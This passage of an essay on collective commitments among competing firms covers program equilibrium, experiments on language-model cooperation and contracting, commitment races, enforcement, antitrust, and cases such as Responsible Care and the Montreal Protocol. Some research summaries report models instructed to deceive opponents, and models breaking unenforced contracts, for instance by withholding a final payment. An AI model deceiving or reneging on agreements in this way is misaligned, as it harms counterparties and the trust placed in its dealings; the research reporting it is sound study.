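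Reischmann and Oechssler proved that if people send only risk-free messages and keep changing them when they see an improvement, they can settle only on efficient outcomes, where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. They then tested the scheme with repeated play in two laboratory environments. In one, subjects all valued the public good equally and knew this. In the other, their valuations differed and they had incomplete information. In both, every stable outcome fitted the prediction, and subjects contributed at significantly higher rates than comparison groups using ordinary voluntary contributions. A statistically significant increase can still be modest, so this result supports trying the scheme, but an advisor can't infer from it how large the benefit would be. The firms would also need several rounds to revise their pledges, and there are few chances to do so when a commitment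 is costly to reverse once in force.

### Commitments written as code

If the broker promises restraint once its rival is bound, and the rival promises restraint once the broker is bound, an overly literal reading could leave neither bound. People avoid this by having the commitment take effect once a set number of parties have signed. Computer programs can avoid it by reading each other's code.

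The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. Each player hands in a program that will choose for it, and each program receives the other's code before choosing. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching programs while the other's stayed the same. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives Tennenholtz's simplest example, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two players who hand it in will cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched does worse.

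A stray comment in one copy would ruin this arrangement. Later researchers therefore designed a program that searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues recount that two copies of this program find their proofs and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. They do so even though they seem to face the lawyer's problem, since each needs a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof.

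In practice, reading code has been difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs analysed their opponents' code so unreliably that the top finishers ignored it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a player may change its code after the inspection, which is the same problem the auditor has with brokers.

Language models can now do some of the reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. A firm that judged nine rivals' programs with this accuracy would get all nine right only 32 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. But newer models probably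 read code better, and firms that wanted others to trust them would write simpler programs than many in the test.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, and told them to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximise their score. Deceptive agents didn't gain much over their opponents. But when the researchers simulated competition between the three types over many generations, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, and the pure score-maximisers won in a game about collecting coins, so readable code allowed cooperation but didn't guarantee it.

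### Contracts and mediators for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They put six models into four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. When the models played once with no further help, they averaged 7 on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 100 is the payoff if all cooperate.

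The researchers then let the models propose and vote on a mediator, which chooses actions for the players that delegate to it and can base its choices on how many have delegated. A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates is in effect a conditional commitment. The average rose to 70 with mediators and to 80 with contracts that attached payments to particular actions. Giving players information about each other's past behaviour raised the average only to between 23 and 32. When the researchers simulated a population in which better-performing models displaced the others, contracts and mediators both brought the score close to 100. However, the games had two or three players and enforced every contract automatically.

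In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played customers and suppliers in an eleven-week catering contract with no enforcement. Their partner was programmed to comply for as long as they did. Depending on the model and its role, they broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games. Among customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones. When they were told not to defect, or were given reasons to comply such as future dealings, the rate fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. The models were told to maximise their own returns, as a loyal agent often will be. The withheld last payments suggest that firms should leave their deposits in escrow until after the final obligation.

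The wording also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models play a two-player board game in which players often need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Contracts that a computer could execute raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with an executable one and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. Players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the further trades they needed, often because they thought the contract had already covered those trades. On boards where one player could finish alone, executable contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so an advisor to the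 stronger player would have had little reason to recommend them.

Each model in that study played against a copy of itself, mostly once per board. None of these experiments tests ten rivals with different costs, where one holdout can block an agreement.

### The race to commit first

A conditional commitment makes it safe to move early, but some commitments reward a firm for moving first at the others' expense. Suppose one of the ten firms irrevocably commits never to sign. If rivals not bound by the rule do no harm, the other nine do best to go ahead without that firm. They get 10 each and it gets 18, so every firm would like to be in its position. If six firms commit never to sign before they hear about one another, the remaining four can't gain from restraint, and all ten end with 0.

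Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Parties that can bind themselves have a reason to choose harsh terms and to commit quickly, before they have thought carefully or learned what others are doing. In the version where a bound firm loses 5 to each unbound rival, nine firms get 5 each without the tenth and 12 each with it. If the tenth has committed to joining only if it is paid 60, the others should pay, since they would still gain slightly. But if two firms make this demand, the other eight would have to pay 15 each for a gain of 12, so they refuse and there is no agreement.

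One reply is that nobody should reward such tactics. If the nine firms are known never to proceed without the tenth, a firm that binds itself not to sign gets 0 instead of the 12 it would get by signing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a milder policy for bargaining with people who demand too much: give in only so often that they can expect to gain nothing by it. The nine firms could go ahead with a probability just below two thirds, so that the holdout would expect slightly less than 12. But this policy is itself a commitment, which the nine have to adopt and make known before the holdout acts, so it may only start the race earlier. They also lose 10 each whenever a holdout ignores the policy and they carry out their threat.

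Another reply is to write each commitment so that its terms can depend on the others. Two firms that each demanded 60 could have promised in advance to drop their demands and sign on ordinary terms if the demands clashed. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied changes of this general kind, which they call "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to agents' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would otherwise have played. A simple promise to back down can still encourage firms to make such demands, because they lose nothing if the demands clash.

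An organiser could collect sealed pledges from the brokers, all on identical terms, and open them on the same day so that nobody gains by pledging before the others. A broker could still announce beforehand that it will never sign. Its rivals would probably have months to respond, because a company usually needs time and its board's approval to bind itself irrevocably. AI agents that exchange code could bind themselves irrevocably in seconds, which leaves much less time to think.

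## Choosing between an industry standard, a law and a treaty

Once the ten brokers have agreed on a text, somebody has to check that they follow it and punish breaches. Their trade association could do this under an industry standard. The brokers could also ask a government to turn the text into law or, if many of their competitors work from abroad, ask several governments for a treaty. In a treaty, each state promises the others that it will restrain the firms on its own territory, so a treaty usually leads to a law in every country that joins.

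| | Industry standard | Law | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Firms that choose to join | Every firm in the country | Firms in every country that joins |
| Speed | Months, if the firms agree | Often years | Often years, plus time for national laws |
| Detection | Inspectors who know the trade but depend on its fees | Officials who can demand records | Governments that mostly report on themselves |
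| Penalty | Expulsion or a lost deposit | Fines, closure, sometimes prison | Trade restrictions or lost aid |
| Cost of compliance | Usually lower, since members write the rules | Usually higher, since one text has to fit all firms | Depends on each national law |
| Ease of repeal | Members can leave or weaken it | The legislature has to vote again | A state can usually withdraw after giving notice |

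An industry standard suits a small trade whose firms can observe one another and lose little business to outsiders. Freight brokerage has many firms and impatient customers, so the broker's advisor should probably prefer a law, which also binds companies that enter the business later. But if shippers can get a quote just as easily from another country, a national law may mainly move business abroad. The brokers would then need a treaty, or a law that applies to anyone who serves domestic customers.

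Ease of repeal can count for or against an instrument. A principal that doubts whether a rule will work may want to be able to drop it after two years. But if complying means hiring and training people, the principal will want a rule that its rivals can't abolish as soon as the money is spent.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Whichever instrument the firms choose, it has to satisfy the same condition. A firm that cares only about profit will obey a rule if the probability of detection times the penalty is at least as large as its gain from breaking the rule:

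p × F ≥ g

In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 6 by cheating. If inspectors detect 30 per cent of breaches, the penalty has to be at least 20, since 0.3 × 20 = 6. With a penalty of 10, a cheating firm expects to pay only 3, so cheating remains profitable. If the authority also takes back the gain from every firm it catches, an additional penalty of 14 is enough.

Poor coverage makes the condition harder to meet. In the version where each unbound rival lowers a bound firm's payoff by 5, a rule that binds eight firms leaves each of them with −2. A firm that broke the rule would get 14, a gain of 16. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 53 to deter it. A trade association can rarely impose a penalty that large, because a member it expels loses only the value of membership.

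Fines in a law can also be too small. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a proposal in Congress to have licensed auditors inspect the leading AI developers, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. If the auditors detected 30 per cent of violations, the fine would deter only violations worth up to $300,000 to the developer, unless a single decision counted as many violations. Bad publicity would add to the penalty, but an advisor can't easily estimate by how much.

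### Responsible Care and the nuclear institute

The American chemical industry tried a standard with hardly any penalties. In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for what careless ones did. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

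The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have procedures for reducing pollution but let them set their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had never done so.

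King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, which covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its line of business.

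Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and from 1990 they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in pace was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed its members down. But neither test showed that it had helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members began to improve faster after 1990.

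The study doesn't settle the matter. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, and the statistical models explained only a small part of the variation between firms. The codes also covered accidents and transport, which the data didn't measure. Still, the result is what we would expect from the enforcement condition, because companies that graded themselves ran little risk of detection and the association wasn't punishing anyone. The industry later tightened the programme, and in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) it responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

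American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended such a body, according to the Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect each plant and gives it a numerical grade. The grades are confidential, but they affect insurance rates, and chief executives hear how their plants have done. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* portrays the institute as a surprising success of self-regulation.

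The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the utilities' position well. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them and cost them money directly. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, every reactor owner has to contribute if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the utilities acted because Three Mile Island made them realise that they were one another's insurers. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

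INPO also had a government regulator behind it. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Closure and the loss of insurance are far larger penalties than anything in Responsible Care, and visits from experienced operators were likely to detect cheating. Companies probably also had less to gain from cheating, because there were few of them and government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that spent more on safety had little reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival.

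INPO's effect is harder to measure, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. But the contrast with chemicals suggests that a private standard needs outside pressure. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through outside organisations or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. A freight brokers' association has no equivalent of the NRC. The closest substitute might be for large shippers to refuse to deal with any broker that failed an independent audit.

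### When competitors may not agree among themselves

A trade association may break the law by punishing its members. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can use to enforce an agreement, which is partly why the chemical association relied on persuasion. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se.

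*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to a proposal under which an AI developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a formal agreement, a court might well treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor are easier to defend, but they still allow one company's failed test to stop another's work. Felstead points out that verification and penalties, which a pause needs to work, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

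A good motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company could still face years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost. The brokers have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because their agreement to have a person approve every large contract could slow service and raise prices, and a shipper might sue over either. The principal should therefore consult an antitrust lawyer before approaching its rivals.

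A statute largely removes this danger because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a legal mandate aren't conspiring with one another. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law. So the brokers may be free to campaign jointly for a rule they couldn't lawfully adopt by agreement among themselves.

Congress could instead exempt certain agreements. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, and two members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce certain security risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it or shut it down. The companies would have to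 notify the Justice Department beforehand but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose played at most an insubstantial part. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

The brokers would probably get little help from this bill. They might argue that automation reduces their ability to oversee their AI systems, but they would also have to show that they weren't trying to protect their profits. In the ten-firm example, each firm joins because it gains 12. If an advisor writes that it recommends a rule for that reason, it may be creating evidence against its principal.

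Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill on the grounds that companies' lawyers discourage cooperation even where the law might allow it. Its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors. Federal officials have been more sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

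Kanter's argument is convincing for companies that warn one another about security flaws, but much less so for companies that agree to slow down. Mondaq observes that the government's 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, often cited as a precedent, doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The dispute continued in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such agreements needed special protection. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reported a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress.

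### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a treaty that restricted a large company's product with that company's support. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so no country could protect itself by restricting only its own factories.

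DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Two years later, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed further American restrictions.

DuPont changed its position twice. In September 1986 the company and the alliance came out in support of international limits on CFCs. DuPont did not yet accept that CFCs had to be eliminated, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs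 completely.

DuPont said that it was following the science, which fits the timing of the second change very well but the first less well. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers didn't establish that CFCs were responsible until the expeditions of 1987.

Others think DuPont expected to profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in about 2 per cent of its revenue, while substitutes would sell at much higher prices and fewer firms could make them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that European producers suspected their American rivals had secretly developed substitutes. But DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and had nothing ready to sell in 1986. Its British rival ICI later began commercial production of the main substitute for refrigerators at about the same time as DuPont.

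DuPont may also have changed its position in 1986 because it faced the prospect of an American law. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate CFCs further, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline for deciding. An American law would have bound DuPont but not ICI or the French producer Atochem, whereas a treaty would bind all three. This is probably the best explanation of the change, and a loyal advisor would reason the same way. The expected profits may still have mattered, because a company that could sell substitutes had less to lose from any limit. None of the explanations requires DuPont to have sacrificed its interests.

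About two dozen governments signed the protocol in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then to halve it over roughly a decade. Developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years. The treaty would take effect in January 1989 if at least eleven parties representing at least two thirds of 1986 world consumption had ratified it.

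Without the second condition, eleven small countries could have bound themselves while the large consumers stayed out. The United States and the European Community each accounted for very roughly 30 per cent of consumption, so if either had refused, almost everyone else would have had to ratify. The brokers' commitment could use the same kind of condition if the ten firms differed greatly in size, because a threshold of eight signatures could be met even if the two missing firms handled half of the freight.

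The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within a year of its start, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties. They were then to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those too. Non-parties that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt. These measures gave producers less reason to move to a country outside the treaty and gave governments a reason to join.

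In the ten-firm example, the tenth firm gains 6 by staying outside when the other nine are bound, so a trade restriction that costs it more than 6 makes joining the better choice. The restriction doesn't need to be harsher to make up for uncertain detection, because everyone knows who has signed. If it also stops the tenth firm from taking business from the other nine, they lose less by going ahead without that firm.

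Every country eventually ratified the protocol, and the parties have since replaced the original cuts with a phase-out. The trade measures don't fully explain why countries joined, because China and India did so only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

The treaty also started from an unusually favourable position. The EPA estimated in 1988 that it would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. The country therefore stood to gain from restraint even if it acted alone, although DuPont may have been better off without restraint whatever its competitors did. Governments also had few producers to watch, and scientists could check the result by measuring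 the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A treaty about delegating decisions to AI would have no such independent measurement.

### When AI does the compliance work

Obeying a rule costs money, even for a firm that wants the rule. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to do more and more of this work cheaply, including testing other AI systems, monitoring for incidents, training staff and filing reports.

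Suppose that in the ten-firm example, 3 of the 8 that each firm spends on restraint goes on records and reports, and AI reduces this to 1. Restraint then costs 6. Each firm gets 14 from a universal rule instead of 12, and the minimum viable coalition shrinks from five firms to four. A firm that breaks the rule gains 4 instead of 6, so at 30 per cent detection a penalty of a little over 13 is enough to deter it. Regulators can use AI too, and if it helped them detect 60 per cent of breaches, a penalty of 10 would deter a firm with the original gain of 6.

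O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", which would let some laws take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. For example, a law against the unauthorised export of AI models that help people without advanced training to engineer pathogens would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1 per cent, for no more than $10,000 per model. Many existing proposals spare small firms by exempting models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. A trigger would instead limit the cost of compliance for every firm the law covers.

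An advisor can suggest this to a principal that supports a rule but can't yet afford to obey it. The principal can back the law now, with a trigger that delays its effect until compliance is cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous capability could arrive before the compliance tool, in which case the law would take effect too late. They also expect regulators to have trouble measuring how much a tool would save. A firm that wanted no rule could ask for a trigger it expected never to be met.

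Some compliance costs will remain. O'Keefe and Frazier note that AI can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait or replace a person whose involvement the rule requires. The brokers' rule requires a person for every large contract, and that person's time is the main expense. AI could keep the records and prepare the quarterly audit, but the brokers would be breaking the rule if it also made the decisions. Automated compliance therefore lowers the cost of rules about testing and disclosure more than the cost of a rule that keeps people in charge.

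## Getting the rule adopted

Somebody has to draft the brokers' rule, explain it to officials and answer its opponents before a legislature will pass it. An industry standard needs similar work before any broker joins it. The work costs money, but every broker benefits, including those that paid nothing.

### Who pays for the campaign

In the ten-firm example, a rule that binds everyone is worth 12 to each firm. Suppose a campaign costs 30 and raises the chance of adoption from 20 to 70 per cent. Each firm then expects to gain 6 from the campaign. The group expects to gain 60, twice the cost, but a firm that paid for the campaign alone would expect to lose 24.

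| Firms that share the cost | Each pays | Net gain of a firm that pays | Gain of a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −24 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | – |

No firm gains from paying unless at least six share the cost, and even then each would prefer to leave it to the others. This is second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from a rule while leaving others to pay for creating or enforcing it. The rule can be used to punish a firm for abandoning restraint, but not for failing to help get it passed.

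The advisor should therefore warn its principal against paying for the campaign alone and suggest a conditional pledge of 3, due only when the other nine firms have promised 3 each. If the campaign would otherwise not happen, a firm that refuses saves 3 and loses 6. This pledge shares the weakness of other thresholds, since nine firms could still profitably go ahead without the tenth. But a mistake does much less harm than it would in a pledge of restraint, because the organiser can return the money.

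The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups pay for such campaigns while others with as much to gain do not. The most important factor in his account is the number of members. If three firms shared the group's expected gain of 60, each would expect 20, any two could cover the cost, and each would notice if another refused. If a thousand firms shared it, each would expect 0.06 and owe 0.03, and collecting each payment would probably cost more than the payment itself.

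A group can also succeed if one member is large. Suppose one of the ten firms receives 60 per cent of the benefit. It expects to gain 36 from the campaign, so it will pay the full cost of 30 if it has to, and the other nine will share 24 without paying. Olson saw a tendency in such groups for small members to exploit large ones. The large firm's advisor should still recommend paying, however unfair that seems, because the firm ends up 6 better off.

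Olson thought that large groups mostly manage to lobby because their associations also sell something that only members can have. If the brokers' association offers insurance worth 5 more to each broker than it costs to provide, it can charge each broker 3 above cost and spend the 30 this raises on the campaign. Each broker joins for the insurance and is 2 better off even before any rule passes. The arrangement fails if an ordinary insurer, which has no campaign to pay for, offers the same cover for less.

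On this account, freight brokers need an association or a few very large firms to begin, whereas each leading AI developer can afford its own lobbyists. But researchers have not settled how much size and inequality matter. Ostrom (2002) still listed both as theoretical puzzles in a review of research on shared resources.

### Paying for penalties

Enforcement raises the same difficulty every year, because inspectors need salaries even when nobody cheats. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied this in 1986 with groups of four people in Japan. They could give money to a common pot that benefited the others, and also pay into a fund that fined whoever had given least. Many paid into the fund, and those who trusted others least paid the most.

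When Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 groups of North Americans, he replicated the main findings. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there was no system of fines. The two nationalities didn't differ in what they paid towards the fines, though he had expected them to.

A principal that says its rivals would cheat on any agreement may be easier to persuade than it sounds, because its distrust is a reason to pay for inspectors as well as a reason to avoid an unenforced promise.

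In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran ran a related experiment in which participants could volunteer to help build a scheme of sanctions. Their efforts stayed high when the cost was small relative to the benefits of the public good. If auditing all ten firms cost 10 a year, each firm would pay 1 to protect a gain of 12, so the brokers' case looks like one of the easier ones.

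### Moving to the group with penalties

People may also be able to choose between a group that punishes and one that doesn't. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave 84 people this choice at the start of each of 30 rounds. Everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a project. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend a token to take three tokens from another member or give another member one.

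Only 37 per cent chose the group with sanctions in the first round, and they earned 39 tokens, against 44 for the others. By the last round, 93 per cent were in that group. They contributed 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few people outside contributed 3 and earned 42. Only about 22 per cent of the high contributors punished anyone.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment as exactly as they could with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. At five of the laboratories, the results met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Zurich, 97 per cent of participants ended in the group with sanctions. In Oxford only 64 per cent did, and they earned hardly more than those outside the group (42.6 tokens against 41.3). In Warsaw 83 per cent joined, but the difference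 in earnings was not statistically significant.

The early reluctance did not replicate, as more than half the participants in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round. But members of the group with sanctions again earned less during the first rounds at every site, and in Valencia they did not pull ahead until after the tenth. A principal that judged a new rule by its first year could easily abandon it too soon.

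The experiment's design favored sanctions more than conditions in most industries would. A participant who left the group with sanctions also lost any share in its project. Any of the ten firms that stayed out would still benefit from the others' restraint. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a standard whose benefits go only to members, such as a certificate that shippers pay extra for.

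### Agreements with and without fines

Penalties can also use up much of the gain they are meant to protect. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups of eight people invest tokens in a shared resource whose returns to everyone fell as the group invested more. When members had 25 tokens each and could neither talk nor fine one another, groups obtained 21 per cent of the largest possible net gain from the resource. When members could pay a fee to fine one another but still could not talk, groups obtained 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent after subtracting the fees and fines.

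Other groups could talk once and then decide whether to have fines. Those that chose fines reached 93 per cent, or 90 after costs, because they rarely needed to use them. Those that talked but decided against fines reached 56 per cent. The groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. But the difference between 9 and 90 is large, and suggests that firms should agree on what counts as a breach before anybody starts punishing. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018) supports this. When people could move between groups and also agree on how members ought to behave, effective sanctions emerged quickly with little need for costly punishment.

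Outside the laboratory, *Covenants With and Without a Sword* points to fishers, irrigators and herders who have watched one another and punished breaches without an external authority. Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but finds no ethnographic or historical evidence that it sustains cooperation in the field. In his account, lasting institutions usually rely on methods that put little burden on the people who use them, and on the fact that people will deal with one another again.

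Retaliation is another difficulty. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) notes that groups often do no better with punishment than without it when the people punished can retaliate. A broker that reports a rival will probably have to deal with that rival again, perhaps as the subject of its next complaint, so the advisor has good reason to prefer an auditor who has no business to lose.

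### Refusing a rule that leaves somebody out

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let outsiders keep the benefits, as in the ten-firm example. Four players each had 20 points per round, and every point contributed to a project returned 0.4 points to each of the four. The players first said whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and the organisation formed only if all of them voted for it. Members shared its cost of 2 points, while outsiders could keep their 20 points and still collect their return from the project.

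If nobody contributes, everybody has 20. The table gives the payoffs when outsiders contribute nothing, and how often the volunteers went ahead.

| Volunteers | A member gets | An outsider gets | How often all volunteers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |

Two volunteers are right to refuse, because they would lose points by going ahead. Three would gain 3.3 points each, yet they went ahead less than a quarter of the time. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version in which each point contributed gave everybody 0.65 points, so three members would get 38.3 points each and the outsider would get 59. The three volunteers still went ahead only 37 per cent of the time, although each could miss out on 18 points by refusing. Groups with four volunteers went ahead 91 per cent of the time.

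If players care only about their own points, and each would be strictly worse off by changing course, theory predicts that they will form the smallest organisation that benefits its members. Barrett worried that treaties would shrink in this way. However, most of the organisations the players formed included all four people, with 83 per cent doing so in the first version and 68 per cent in the second. But groups often formed none. In the first version, they had an organisation in only 43 per cent of rounds, though the share rose as they gained experience.

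Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, so players may also have refused in order to force the outsider to join next time. Both explanations make a threshold of ten signatures more believable than it seemed, because a firm that stays outside can't count on the other nine to go ahead without it.

The same attitude can lead a principal to reject a rule that would help it. When unbound rivals do no harm, nine restrained firms get 10 each and the holdout gets 18, which a manager may find intolerable. The advisor should point out that refusing puts 10 at risk in the hope of getting 12, which is worthwhile only if the chance of bringing the holdout in is above 83 per cent. Managers who understand this risk may still refuse because they care about fairness, and that is their decision.

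### Voting to keep the dilemma

So far, people have mostly accepted limits that covered everybody. But Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, found much less support for a rule that would have completely solved the problem. They recruited 768 students at Berkeley and Brown and let 528 of them choose between an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and the same game with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting.

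| Own choice and partner's choice | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperates, partner defects | 3 | 2 |
| Defects, partner cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax makes cooperating the better choice for each player, so two selfish players get 8 each instead of the 5 each they get by defecting without it. The tax looks bad because it lowers the payoff for every combination of choices. Most students played five rounds of one game with different partners and then chose the game for the next five.

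A majority, 53.6 per cent, chose the prisoner's dilemma. Among the students who voted, players cooperated in 96 per cent of their decisions in the taxed game and 23 per cent in the dilemma, and they earned 7.7 points a round in the taxed game, compared with 5.9 in the dilemma.

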